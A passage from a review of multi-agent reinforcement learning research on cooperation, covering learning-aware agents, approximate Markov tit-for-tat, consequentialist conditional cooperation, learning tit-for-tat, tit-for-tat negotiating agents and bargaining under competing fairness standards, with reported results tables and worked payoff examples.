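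In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained networks to influence naive learners, which play a batch of games, update their policies and then play again. The trained network sees the whole series, so it can observe how its own moves change the learner's later behaviour.

Their method credits a move with the rewards that follow in later games. A naive learner updates on a whole batch of games at once, so one move in one game slightly affects its behaviour in every game of the next batch. The method therefore adds up a move's small effects on the rewards in all of those games, because averaging them would make the signal vanish in large batches. Unlike LOLA, it does not require the agent to know its partner's policy or learning rule.

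Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, summarise Meulemans and colleagues' explanation of the resulting cooperation. Extortion is the best strategy against a naive learner, but when two agents that have learned to extort meet, each gives the other a reason to cooperate more. Agents trained in a mixed population learn to extort naive learners, and their encounters with other learning-aware agents turn that extortion into mutual cooperation.

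This is compatible with the earlier result that two extortionate strategies earn only the mutual-defection payoff against each other, because that result applies to fixed strategies. An agent that can still learn does better by cooperating more with an extortioner. If two agents extort each other and both can still learn, both can move away from defection.

Weis and colleagues tested whether this process needed separate naive learners. They trained small networks in 100-round games where mutual cooperation earned each player 1 point a round, mutual defection earned 0, exploiting a cooperator earned 2 and being exploited lost 1. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy had five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents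 were not told which kind of opponent they faced.

The researchers trained the learning agents with two methods. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) is a standard method that makes a move more likely if it turns out better than expected. Predictive policy improvement (PPI), which the researchers introduced, trains a network to predict how play will continue, then uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead and favours moves with better predicted results. With both methods, the agents learned to cooperate with each other.

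To find out why, Weis and colleagues reproduced the process one stage at a time:

1. They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. It learned to work out during the game what kind of opponent it had, and to switch to the best response.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by exploiting its tendency to adapt. Extortion earned about 0.9 points a round with PPI and 1.25 with A2C.
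3. They trained two of these extortionate agents against each other. Cooperation increased both within games and over the course of training.

The third stage was less reliable with A2C agents. They also moved towards cooperation at first, but in some of the five runs they later fell back into mutual defection.

Two further experiments tested whether the agents needed to identify their opponents. In the first, Weis and colleagues gave each agent the exact probabilities of any fixed strategy it faced, or a marker if the opponent was another learner. The learners ended up defecting against each other. They no longer had to adapt to an unknown opponent during the game, so a partner had much less to influence.

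In the second experiment, the agents trained only against another learner and again ended in defection. PPI's pretraining data also changed, from games between random strategies to sequences of random moves. Either change could explain PPI's result, but A2C had no pretraining and also ended in defection.

### Two reasons why variety helps

Wolfe and Plotkin's agents play the same game as those of Weis and colleagues, except for the scale of the payoffs, since c is half of b in both. Both sets of agents care only about their own payoffs, unlike the fairness-minded learners of McAvoy and colleagues. But variety has a different role in each explanation.

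In Wolfe and Plotkin's model, varied learning rates preserve reciprocity already present in the random starting population. Some agents start with a high p, and the slow learners among them keep it long enough for reciprocity to become profitable again. If no agent starts out reciprocal, different learning speeds cannot create reciprocity. Once enough reciprocal agents have survived the early collapse, the population can reach GTFT without varied learning rates, but it still needs them to recover from shocks.

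In Weis and colleagues' account, agents learn to adapt during the game because they face hundreds of different strategies, and one fixed response cannot do well against them all. Their adaptation makes it profitable for other agents to influence them. The opponents' identities also have to stay hidden, since cooperation disappeared when the agents knew whom they were facing.

A group of companies whose agents learn at different speeds would meet Wolfe and Plotkin's condition, but this would not help if every agent began as a defector. A single developer could meet the condition of Weis and colleagues by training against many kinds of opponents. But their explanation still requires both sides to be open to influence, and a developer controls only its own agent.

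Both explanations also rest on very simple agents. Wolfe and Plotkin's agents have two adjustable numbers and use the same strategy against everyone. They cannot learn extortion or win-stay lose-shift, and Wolfe and Plotkin acknowledge that extortionate strategies might change what happens in the unforgiving state. The networks that Weis and colleagues trained can remember a whole game, but they are tiny by current standards and played only the prisoner's dilemma. Neither set of agents had to agree on how to divide a gain.

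### Newcomers that train to exploit

Neither group tested its final population against a newcomer trained specifically to exploit it. If Wolfe and Plotkin's population played exactly GTFT, a newcomer would gain nothing by cheating, though it could still lower its partners' scores.

Before the population reaches GTFT, however, a newcomer that could tell its partners apart might profit by defecting against the most forgiving ones and cooperating with the rest. At step 5,800, the agents' values of q averaged 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.13, so a substantial minority were probably above the limit of about 0.5. Against a partner with q = 0.6, a constant defector earns 0.6 points a round, compared with 0.5 for a cooperator.

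The agents that Weis and colleagues trained may be more vulnerable, because the ability that leads them to cooperate is the one the extortioner exploited in the second stage. During training, an agent facing extortion can change its weights and extort in return. If its owner then deploys it with fixed weights, it can still adapt within each game but can no longer learn from one game to the next. A rival trained against a copy of it would be in much the same position as the second-stage extortioner.

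The final agents might resist extortion better than the frozen one did, because they had also trained against partners that tried to extort them. A test would be to freeze them, train a new agent against them and see whether the new agent earned more than the 1 point a round from mutual cooperation.

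## Building tit-for-tat into trained policies

The agents in the previous section had to discover reciprocity during training. From 2017, several researchers tried building it in instead. They trained neural networks to play a game, then wrote a rule based on tit-for-tat (TFT) for how the agent should respond to its partner. This lets the designer set how much the agent forgives, as choosing q does in generous tit-for-tat (GTFT).

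### When no move is labelled "cooperate"

In the Coin Game, a player can move up, down, left or right. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player 2 points. None of the four moves is a defection in itself, because a step left may lead to the player's own coin or to the other player's. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) therefore defines cooperation and defection in such games as two separate sets of policies, not as actions.

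Ordinary training does not reliably produce a policy that reciprocates. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained pairs of selfish agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 5% chance of ending after each round. The agents could remember one round, and every game began as if both had just cooperated. Even so, they reliably learned to cooperate only when the researchers changed the payoffs to make cooperating the better move in a single round.

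A designer can instead follow Clifton's three-part scheme by training a cooperative policy and a punishment policy separately, then writing a rule for switching between them. Clifton lists three options for that rule:

- **Observed action:** switch if the partner's move differs from the one the cooperative policy would have made.
- **Own reward:** switch if the agent's average reward falls too far below what mutual cooperation should bring.
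- **Trained detector:** switch if a network trained to recognise cooperation puts the probability that the partner is cooperating too low.

### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

Lerer and Peysakhovich's method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), first appeared in 2017. It watches the partner's actions but judges them by how much the partner gains. It works as follows:

1. Train two agents together, rewarding each for the sum of both players' payoffs. This produces the cooperative policy.
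2. Train two more agents together, rewarding each only for its own payoff. This produces the defecting policy, which serves as the punishment.
3. Begin the real game with the cooperative policy. If the partner makes a move a where the cooperative policy would have made a*, simulate many continuations from each move, with both players cooperating afterwards. The difference in the partner's average total is the debit for that move, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a*), where s is the current situation.
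4. Add each debit to a running total, and keep cooperating while the total stays below a threshold.
5. Once the total passes the threshold, use simulations to find a number of rounds k for which mutual defection would cost the partner more than α times the total, with α above 1. Defect for k rounds, set the total back to zero and return to the cooperative policy.

Under the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, a single defection adds 2 to the debit, and each round of mutual defection lowers the partner's payoff by 2. With δ = 0.9 and a threshold of zero, one round of punishment reduces the partner's payoff by only 1.8 because the loss comes a round later. Two rounds reduce it by 3.42, so k = 2 is enough if α is only slightly above 1.

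Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that if the agent's estimates are exact and its threshold is zero, the partner does best by cooperating whenever amTFT does. The proof requires that the partner would lose more from permanent mutual defection than 1/δ times its largest possible gain from one deviation. With the standard payoffs, this means 2/(1 − δ) > 2/δ, so δ must be above 1/2, the same boundary as for grim trigger.

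Unlike TFT, amTFT returns to cooperation after k rounds of punishment, whatever the partner did during them. A constant defector facing two-round punishments earns 5, 1 and 1 in turn, an average of 2.33, while amTFT averages 0.67. GTFT with q = 1/3 gives the same averages. With k-round punishments, amTFT averages 1/(k + 1) less per round than the 1 point it could have guaranteed itself, so lengthening punishments has the same effect here as lowering q. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α after each punishment, which would make repeated attempts at exploitation less and less profitable.

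### How amTFT performed

Lerer and Peysakhovich compared amTFT with the two policies it is built from and with a version of grim trigger that defects forever once the partner's move differs from the cooperative policy's. The table shows the average total points scored in the Coin Game by the agent named on the left, over 1,000 games per pairing.

| Agent | Against the cooperative policy | Against the defecting policy | Against its own copy |
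|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative policy | 68 | −56 | 68 |
| Defecting policy | 109 | 2 | 2 |
| amTFT | 69 | −14 | 63 |
| Grim trigger | 109 | 2 | 2 |

A partner earned 65 points by cooperating with amTFT and 32 by defecting, whereas with the purely cooperative policy it earned 68 by cooperating and 109 by defecting. Against a defector, amTFT still earned 16 points less than it would have by defecting too, so its protection against exploitation was incomplete.

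Grim trigger failed because there are often several equally good routes to a coin, and it treated any unexpected step as a defection. As a result, it defected against its own copy and even against a pure cooperator. amTFT avoids this because a different route that leaves the partner no better off has an expected debit of zero. This is strong evidence against comparing actions directly in any game with many ways to cooperate.

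The partners in these tests had fixed policies, but Lerer and Peysakhovich also paired fixed "teachers" with untrained agents that learned to maximise their own payoffs in the Coin Game. Learners paired with the cooperative policy learned to exploit it, and those paired with the defecting policy slowly learned to grab every coin too. Learners paired with amTFT learned to cooperate, and both sides earned more as a result.

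The teacher experiment tests exploitability better than the table does, because the learner could search for its own way to cheat. But it covered only one game and one kind of learner, and that learner may have missed subtler exploits. The researchers tried to repeat the experiment in a version of the video game Pong, but training became unstable when they gave later rewards enough weight for punishment to matter.

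### Judging by reward or with a trained detector

To calculate a debit, amTFT must see the partner's moves and know the partner's payoffs. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, proposed a method that needs neither during play. A consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC) agent cooperates while its own average reward is above a threshold and defects while it is below. The threshold is

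(1 − α)ρ_CC + αρ_CD,

where ρ_CC is the agent's average reward when both players cooperate and ρ_CD its average when it cooperates with a defector. Here α is a slack parameter between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the agent more lenient. A partner that has pushed the agent below the threshold can restore cooperation sooner by giving it extra reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize".

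CCC was tested in a game called Fishery, in which two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Young fish appear on one side and mature as they swim to the other. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so cooperating means leaving young fish for the partner. CCC agents kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting them.

In short games, luck can push a cooperative agent's reward below its long-run average. The researchers therefore simulated batches of cooperative games and replaced the first term's average with a low percentile of the simulated totals. In their Fishery example, they used the 10th percentile and α = 0.05.

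Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that a partner that keeps a CCC agent's average payoff below its threshold earns no more in the long run than it would from mutual defection, but this penalty doesn't apply if the partner keeps the agent just above the threshold. With the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs and α = 0.05, the long-run threshold is 2.85. A partner that defects in slightly less than one round in 20 leaves the agent with just over 2.85 per round and earns almost 3.1 itself, and the agent never responds.

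CCC can also be slow to detect a defector. In the Pong version that both papers used, a player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2, so the best joint strategy is to hit the ball back and forth without trying to score. Peysakhovich and Lerer added a risky version in which the player scored on loses 20 points with 10% probability and nothing otherwise, so the expected loss is still 2. In the table, the loss to a defector is how much less the agent earned than if it had defected too.

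| Game | Agent | Average with its own copy | Loss to a defector | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Pong | CCC | 0 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Standard Pong | amTFT | −1.6 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky Pong | CCC | −0.2 | 12.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky Pong | amTFT | −3.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

In standard Pong, CCC did about as well as amTFT with much less computation. In risky Pong, games of 1,000 time steps were too short for the rare 20-point losses to reveal a defector reliably, so defecting against CCC became profitable. amTFT evaluated each move by its expected effect, so it did not have to wait for the losses. A purchasing agent that judged its supplier only by results would have the same difficulty if the supplier cut corners in ways that caused rare but very large losses.

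A trained detector can estimate how cooperative a partner is from a stretch of play, without comparing individual moves. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, mixed a cooperative and a defecting policy in different proportions and trained a network to make this estimate. Their agent then chose a mixture slightly more cooperative than its partner's. Two such agents can gradually become more cooperative with each other, but an agent facing a defector moves towards defection.

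However, the estimates only rank players, so a player rated 0.6 is more cooperative than one rated 0.3 but not necessarily twice as cooperative. The rule therefore doesn't guarantee that a partner loses more from a lower rating than it gains by cheating. The detector also learned from policies that its designers generated, so it might misjudge a partner that another company had trained to cooperate in an unfamiliar way.

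### Partners that are still learning

All of these methods compare the partner with policies that finished training before the game. A partner that is still learning to cooperate may play badly at first. *Towards cooperation in learning games* (Clifton and Riché, 2020) proposed learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT), which punishes a partner for departing from an agreed way of learning. The principals first agree on a welfare function and on a class of algorithms for maximising it.

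An L-TFT agent fits two models to its partner's actions. One represents a partner that uses an agreed algorithm with an unknown amount of random exploration. The other is a flexible network that simply predicts the partner's actions. If the flexible model fits clearly better, the agent infers that the partner has departed from the agreement. It then tries to minimise the partner's reward for one episode, which lasts 20 time steps in the experiments.

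L-TFT agents also announce when they are punishing, and a partner of the same kind does not retaliate. amTFT has no such signal. Suppose two amTFT agents with a threshold of zero and two-round punishments play the prisoner's dilemma, and one defects by mistake. Each then treats the other's punishment as a new offence, so they fall into the same three-round cycle as TFT and win-stay lose-shift and average 2 points instead of 3. The announcement prevents this only if it is honest, because a partner that falsely claimed to be punishing could defect without being punished.

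In the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, pairs of L-TFT agents learned to cooperate. Clifton and Riché also built an exploiter that ran its own copy of the L-TFT test and defected only when it expected to go undetected, but it eventually cooperated too. A naive selfish learner did not do well against L-TFT, but L-TFT also got low payoffs when punishing it.

### Punishing too readily or too rarely

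Every switching rule can punish a cooperative partner or miss one that is cheating. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the general problem that players who cannot observe each other perfectly sometimes punish innocent partners, so they have to balance deterrence against the harm from those mistakes.

When Stastny and colleagues used amTFT, simulating far ahead made the debit so noisy that the agent often detected defections that had not happened. They stopped simulating future play for the debit and compared only the immediate rewards of the partner's actual move and the cooperative one. This reduces the noise, but a move made now for a gain several rounds later adds nothing to the debit until the gain arrives.

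Noise is a particular problem for amTFT because it adds up its estimates and resets the total only after a punishment. Suppose each round's estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and the threshold is 2. Then amTFT has about a 30% chance of punishing a partner that always cooperates by round 100, and about a 60% chance by round 400. Doubling the threshold only delays the problem, because the chance still reaches about 30% by round 400.

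A designer could clear the debit every 20 rounds so that old errors don't build up. But a partner could then take almost 2 points in every 20 rounds, or almost 0.1 a round, for as long as the game lasted. In the Coin Game, where the victim loses 2 points for each point taken, the agent would lose almost 0.2 a round. The table shows the results for other thresholds, assuming the same noise.

| Threshold, with the debit cleared every 20 rounds | Most a partner can take unpunished | Chance of punishing a constant cooperator in any 20 rounds |
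|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Almost 0.05 a round | 21% |
| 2 points | Almost 0.1 a round | 2% |
| 3 points | Almost 0.15 a round | Less than 0.1% |

Without regular resets, a partner could take at most 2 points in the whole game before being punished, if the estimates are exact and the threshold is 2. The original amTFT is therefore harder to exploit in this way, but more likely to punish innocent partners in long games.

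Unlike GTFT, whose punishments are random, a fixed threshold always lets small gains pass and punishes only once they add up. A learning opponent can discover this allowance by trial and error, just as it can learn to defect every other round against tit-for-two-tats. Clifton suggests training several punishment policies, some more forgiving than others, and choosing at random which to deploy. This would make the allowance harder to predict.

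Clifton and Riché measured both errors by varying how much evidence L-TFT needed before punishing. They used a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation earns −1 a round and mutual defection −2. The table gives averages over 4,000 rounds. The exploiter in the last two columns assumes that L-TFT needs 95% confidence before punishing, even when the actual threshold is lower.

| Confidence L-TFT needs before punishing | L-TFT with its own copy | L-TFT against the exploiter | Exploiter |
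|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | −1.24 | −0.91 | −1.81 |
| 75% | −1.12 | −1.21 | −1.35 |
| 95% | −1.11 | −1.41 | −0.98 |

The strictest setting did worst when paired with a copy of itself, but the exploiter lost heavily against it after guessing wrong. The most lenient setting lost the most to the exploiter. The exploiter earned about as much as it would have from steady mutual cooperation, given standard errors as high as 0.1.

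In the only equilibrium that Clifton and Riché found, a principal deploying L-TFT randomized between two levels of strictness, choosing the 95% setting with probability 0.88 and the 55% setting with probability 0.12. The other principal usually deployed a strict L-TFT agent but sometimes deployed the exploiter. In longer games, every pairing converged to mutual cooperation, so the exploitation was temporary.

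### What later research kept

Stastny and colleagues (2021) kept amTFT's basic design but simplified the debit and replaced the selfish punishment policy with one that minimises the partner's reward, as L-TFT does. This can shorten the punishment needed to deter cheating, but it makes each round of mistaken punishment more harmful. They also let the cooperative policy maximise welfare functions other than the sum of payoffs.

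Since then, much of the research has turned to agents that learn how to respond to a partner instead of following a hand-written switching rule. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes LOLA as having rediscovered TFT through learning. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews LOLA, its successors, and newer methods such as Advantage Alignment and in-context inference, but not amTFT. It still uses the Coin Game as a benchmark.

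Lee and colleagues' method, DUOS, learns the rule that updates an agent's policy. Like CCC, it does not need the partner's payoffs during play. Lee and colleagues also build opponents to exploit their agent, as Clifton and Riché did, but they make this part of training. In each of six rounds, they train an exploiter against the current update rule, then train the rule further against a mixture that includes the exploiters found so far. DUOS had the highest average score in their tournaments across several games.

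Researchers have also used hand-written conditional cooperators to test trained agents. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced a suite of games in which some partners forgive one defection and others forgive none. It suggests that an agent facing the unforgiving partners should probably cooperate until it is too late for them to retaliate, then defect. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) includes partners with the simplest kind of threshold, which defect forever after one, two or three defections. Another partner plays tit-for-tat but sometimes defects unprompted. *Hypothetical Minds* (2024) notes that playing strict tit-for-tat against this partner would lead to alternating retaliation, so a good agent has to forgive.

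If agents can run each other's code, they may not need to keep a debit. A program in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) simulates the move its opponent would make against an unconditional cooperator, then makes that move itself. It can refuse to cooperate with a defector as early as the first round, but companies would have to give each other access to their negotiating agents.

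Both amTFT and CCC also assume that any two cooperative policies work well together. For amTFT, Lerer and Peysakhovich further assume that all cooperative policies divide the total payoff in the same way. They acknowledge that without these conditions, the agents also have to agree on how to cooperate and how to split the gains, and they leave that problem open. The assumptions are reasonable in the symmetric Coin Game, but they rule out most negotiations, where a partner may follow a different but equally fair agreement.

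## Bargaining when there are several fair agreements

The closest thing to cooperating in a negotiation is making a concession, so a natural way to adapt tit-for-tat (TFT) is to concede as much as the other side just conceded. Programmers have built negotiating agents on this rule since the 1990s. It can work when both sides are moving towards the same idea of a fair deal, although an opponent can make its concessions look bigger than they are. If the two sides disagree about what is fair, both may refuse to concede.

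### Matching the other side's concessions

Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, described in 1998 how software agents could bargain over services within and between companies. Two agents exchange offers until one accepts or the time runs out. Each agent has a tactic for calculating its next offer on each issue, such as price or delivery time. Some tactics depend on the time left. A "Boulware" agent holds its position until just before the deadline, while a "conceder" quickly moves to the worst terms it would accept. Three other tactics imitate the opponent:

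- **Relative tit-for-tat** reproduces a recent change in the opponent's offer in percentage terms.
- **Random absolute tit-for-tat** reproduces the amount of the change, then adjusts it by a small random amount so that the agents don't get stuck.
- **Averaged tit-for-tat** reproduces the opponent's average percentage change over several offers.

Suppose a buyer opens at 50, a seller opens at 100, and the seller comes down to 90. A buyer that matches amounts raises its offer to 60. A buyer that matches percentages multiplies its offer by 100/90, raising it to 55.6. If the seller keeps lowering its price in small steps, the first buyer will meet it at 75 and the second at about 70.7. The choice between amounts and percentages therefore affects how the two sides divide the gain, even though both buyers are reciprocating.

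The opening offers matter even more. The table shows the final price if the buyer always opens at 50 and can afford every price listed.

| Seller's opening price | Final price if the buyer matches amounts | Final price if the buyer matches percentages |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75 | 70.7 |
| 150 | 100 | 86.6 |
| 200 | 125 | 100 |

A seller can fake a concession by opening with a price it never expected to get and then coming down. The buyer sees a large concession and makes a large one in return, although the seller has given up nothing it could have had. Tit-for-tat doesn't have this weakness in the prisoner's dilemma, because the payoffs determine what counts as cooperation.

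### What counts as a concession

When a deal covers several issues, one can measure a concession by how much the side making it loses or by how much the other side gains. Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2013), in *A Tit for Tat Negotiation Strategy for Real-Time Bilateral Negotiations*, point out that the concession made in reply can also be measured either way, so there are four ways to reciprocate. Their Nice Tit for Tat Agent measures both concessions by its own utility, a score from 0 to 1 for how good a deal is for it. It uses its own utility because an agent knows its own utility but can only estimate its opponent's.

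Mirroring the opponent would make the agent too generous. If the opponent offered a deal worth 0.5 to the agent, the agent would give up 0.5 in return and settle for half of what it wanted, even if other deals were much better for both sides. The agent therefore estimates the opponent's preferences from its offers and aims for the Nash point, the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. If the opponent has come 70% of the way to that point, the agent comes 70% of the way from its own side.

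This still leaves room for fake concessions. Suppose a supplier doesn't care whether it delivers on Monday or Friday, but Monday delivery is worth 0.2 to the buyer. The supplier can first ask for Friday and later "concede" Monday. The buyer counts this as a gain of 0.2 and gives up something of real value in return. The buyer could avoid this by measuring how much the supplier loses from the change, but it would have to infer that loss from the supplier's offers, and the early requests for Friday make Friday look valuable to the supplier. The same trick can distort the buyer's estimate of the Nash point.

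Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2011), in *Towards a Quantitative Concession-Based Classification Method of Negotiation Strategies*, measured concessions by their cost to the side making them. An agent's concession rate is 0 if it never asks for less than its own best deal, and 1 if it goes all the way to its opponent's best deal. In between, the rate is

(1 − m)/(1 − f),

where m is the lowest utility the agent asked for and f is what it would get from the opponent's best deal. If m is 0.6 and f is 0.2, the rate is 0.5. A high rate does not mean that the opponent benefited, because an offer can be bad for both sides. An agent that made random offers had a rate of 0.97 against an opponent that steadily conceded.

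The researchers tested the entrants to a 2010 competition for negotiating agents, along with some standard tactics. Each agent had three minutes to negotiate with an opponent that steadily lowered its demands, and three minutes with one that never changed them. The table gives the rates for a simple tit-for-tat agent and the competition's top three.

| Agent | Concession rate against the steady conceder | Concession rate against the opponent that never moved |
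|---|---|---|
| Simple tit-for-tat | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Agent K (first place) | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Yushu (second) | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| Nozomi (third) | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Tit-for-tat rewarded concessions and resisted stubbornness, as its designers intended, but the most successful entrants gave much less to an opponent that was already conceding. The Nice Tit for Tat Agent reached the final of the 2011 competition, but later analysis found that it didn't exploit conceding opponents enough to rank at the top. *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) similarly found that the most adaptive strategies in that competition did well against a range of opponents but did not necessarily win. As in Axelrod's tournaments, these rankings depend on who entered, and agents that exploit conceders do better when there are many of them in the field.

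More recent work, such as *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), trains neural networks to bargain against scripted agents like these. Training a network only on its own results would strongly reward the inflated opening, because opening at 200 instead of 100 against the buyer that matches amounts raises the final price by 50.

### Several standards of fairness

Concession matching also assumes that each side starts by demanding more than it considers fair. Suppose two companies can sign either of two contracts. The first is worth 4 to company 1 and 1 to company 2, and the second is worth 2 to each. If they can't agree, both get 0. Stastny and colleagues use this game, an asymmetric version of a classic puzzle in which two friends want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers.

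Different welfare functions recommend different agreements:

| Standard | Recommended agreement | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sum of payoffs (utilitarian) | First contract | 4 and 1 |
| Best result for the worse-off player (egalitarian) | Second contract | 2 and 2 |
| Largest product of gains (Nash) | Even lottery between the contracts | 3 and 1.5 |
| Gains in proportion to the most each player could get (Kalai–Smorodinsky) | Even lottery between the contracts | 3 and 1.5 |

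The product of the payoffs is 4 for either contract and 4.5 for the lottery. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard, player 1 should gain twice as much as player 2, because player 1 could get at most 4 and player 2 at most 2.

All these standards are impartial: they would give the same ranking if the players swapped places. Impartiality alone rules out some agreements. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a choice between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). Player 2 prefers the second, but every impartial standard ranks it lower, because (1, 11) counts the same as (11, 1), and both players get more from (15, 10) than from (11, 1). In a symmetric game with contracts worth (3, 2) and (2, 3), every impartial standard supports tossing a fair coin. Several reasonable answers remain when the game is asymmetric.

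There is no neutral way to choose between these standards either, because each lacks a property that people might want. The utilitarian standard depends on how we compare the players' payoffs. If we tripled the scale of player 2's payoffs, the contracts would be worth (4, 3) and (2, 6), and the second would have the higher sum. The Nash standard would still select the even lottery, but it can make a player worse off when the available gains increase. The Kalai–Smorodinsky standard avoids both problems, but its result can change when we remove an option other than the one it selected.

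These differences can stop a concession-matching agent from making progress. Suppose player 1 follows the Nice Tit for Tat rule and aims for the lottery, while player 2 believes in equality. Player 2 proposes the second contract, which is its favourite and which it also considers fair, so it has no reason to concede. Player 1 sees no concession to match and keeps proposing the first contract. Nice Tit for Tat's separate rule for accepting offers near the deadline might still produce an agreement, but only on player 2's terms.

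### How trained agents handle the disagreement

Stastny and colleagues tested whether agents trained to cooperate would fail in this way. They used LOLA, which accounts for how its partner learns, and a version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), which punishes a partner that gains too much by departing from the cooperative policy. They trained the agents in two social dilemmas, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, and in two bargaining problems. One of the bargaining problems was a repeated version of the contract game, in which both players choose a contract simultaneously each round.

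The other was an asymmetric Coin Game, in which a "cooperation coin" and a "disagreement coin" appear on a grid at the same time. The players can collect the cooperation coin only by stepping on it together, and it is worth more to one of them. Only the player whose colour matches the disagreement coin can collect it. Total payoff is highest when the players always collect the cooperation coin together. Under a standard that also takes equality into account, the player who gains less from the cooperation coin can sometimes take a disagreement coin without being punished.

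The amTFT agents maximised either the sum of payoffs or that sum minus a penalty for inequality. The researchers scored each pair by how much its result improved on disagreement, as a share of the greatest possible improvement. They calculated this under each standard in the experiment and kept the higher score, so a pair could score 1 by fully satisfying either standard.

In the two dilemmas, independently trained agents usually cooperated. In the bargaining games, independently trained agents with the same fairness standard scored slightly lower than agents trained together, and those with different standards scored much lower. In the repeated contract game, LOLA agents from different training runs failed to coordinate even though nobody had given them a standard, because different runs had settled on different efficient agreements. Two companies could therefore end up with incompatible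 negotiators without having made different choices about fairness.

The amTFT agents failed for different reasons in the two bargaining games. In the contract game, an agent expecting the first contract did not treat a partner that chose the second as a defector, because the partner got 0 when it could have had 1 and so gained nothing by choosing differently. The agent kept choosing the first contract while both earned nothing. In the asymmetric Coin Game, a partner that took its own coin for the sake of equality did gain from it, so an agent that aimed to maximize the sum of payoffs sometimes classified this as defection and punished it.

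In this Coin Game, pairs scored 0.82 when both agents aimed to maximise total reward and 0.95 when both aimed to avoid inequality. Pairs with different standards scored 0.12 in one assignment but 0.92 when the agents swapped standards. This is probably because each agent insisted on the standard that favoured it in the first case, but followed the standard that favoured its partner in the second.

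The size of these effects is uncertain. Stastny and colleagues discarded amTFT runs in the contract game when training for the largest sum of payoffs produced the equal outcome instead. In the asymmetric Coin Game, almost all the LOLA agents were close to the egalitarian outcome, so those labelled "utilitarian" differed only slightly from the rest and had little extra trouble playing with them. The basic failure in the contract game does not depend on these details, since two agents that always choose different contracts will get nothing.

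### Accepting more than one standard

A modified version of amTFT has a set of acceptable standards instead of just one. The agent starts with one standard from its set and chooses again from the set if it detects that its partner is following a different one. It punishes only if it detects an actual defection. With this change, the agents' average payoffs in the contract game came close to the best achievable, and coordination failed only when the two sets had no standard in common. In the asymmetric Coin Game, pairs in which at least one agent accepted both standards scored between 0.69 and 0.95.

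The next table shows what this rule implies for the contract game, ignoring the rounds the agents spend finding a shared standard. Player 1's payoff is listed first.

| Player 1 accepts | Player 2 accepts only the sum | Player 2 accepts only equality | Player 2 accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sum | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Only equality | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Both | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

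The bottom right entry assumes that both agents pick each standard with equal probability until they match. They have a 50% chance of matching on each attempt, so they fail once on average before they agree. If they shared ten standards that each recommended a different agreement, they would fail nine times on average. Stastny and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the standards that a partner is likely to hold.

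They also say that replacing one standard with a set that includes it leaves both players at least as well off. The table shows that this depends on the partner. If player 2 accepts only equality, player 1 gains 2 points by accepting both standards instead of only the sum. But if player 2 already accepts both, player 1 loses a point a round by making the same change.

An agent can also be stubborn while accepting every standard. Suppose both agents accept both standards, but player 1 chooses the sum 90% of the time while player 2 chooses each half the time. They will settle on the first contract nine times out of ten, with average payoffs of 3.8 and 1.1. If player 2 also chooses its own favourite 90% of the time, they match in only 18% of attempts and fail four or five times on average before they agree.

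### Insisting or accommodating

Each principal must therefore decide how flexible to make its agent. Each principal can insist on its preferred contract or accommodate by accepting either contract. We leave out the option of accepting only the standard that favours the other side.

| | Player 2 insists | Player 2 accommodates |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 insists** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Player 1 accommodates** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

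This is structured like the game of chicken, in which each driver wants the other to swerve but both do worst if neither swerves. It has two equilibria in which one player insists and the other accommodates, and each player prefers the one in which the other accommodates.

The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which both players choose at random. Suppose player 2 insists with probability s. Player 1 averages 4(1 − s) by insisting and 2s + 3(1 − s) by accommodating. These are equal when s is 1/3. The same calculation for player 2 shows that player 1 must also insist with probability 1/3. Talks fail when both insist, which happens 1/9 of the time, and the average payoffs are about 2.67 for player 1 and 1.33 for player 2. Both players would do better if both always accommodated, but then either could gain by insisting.

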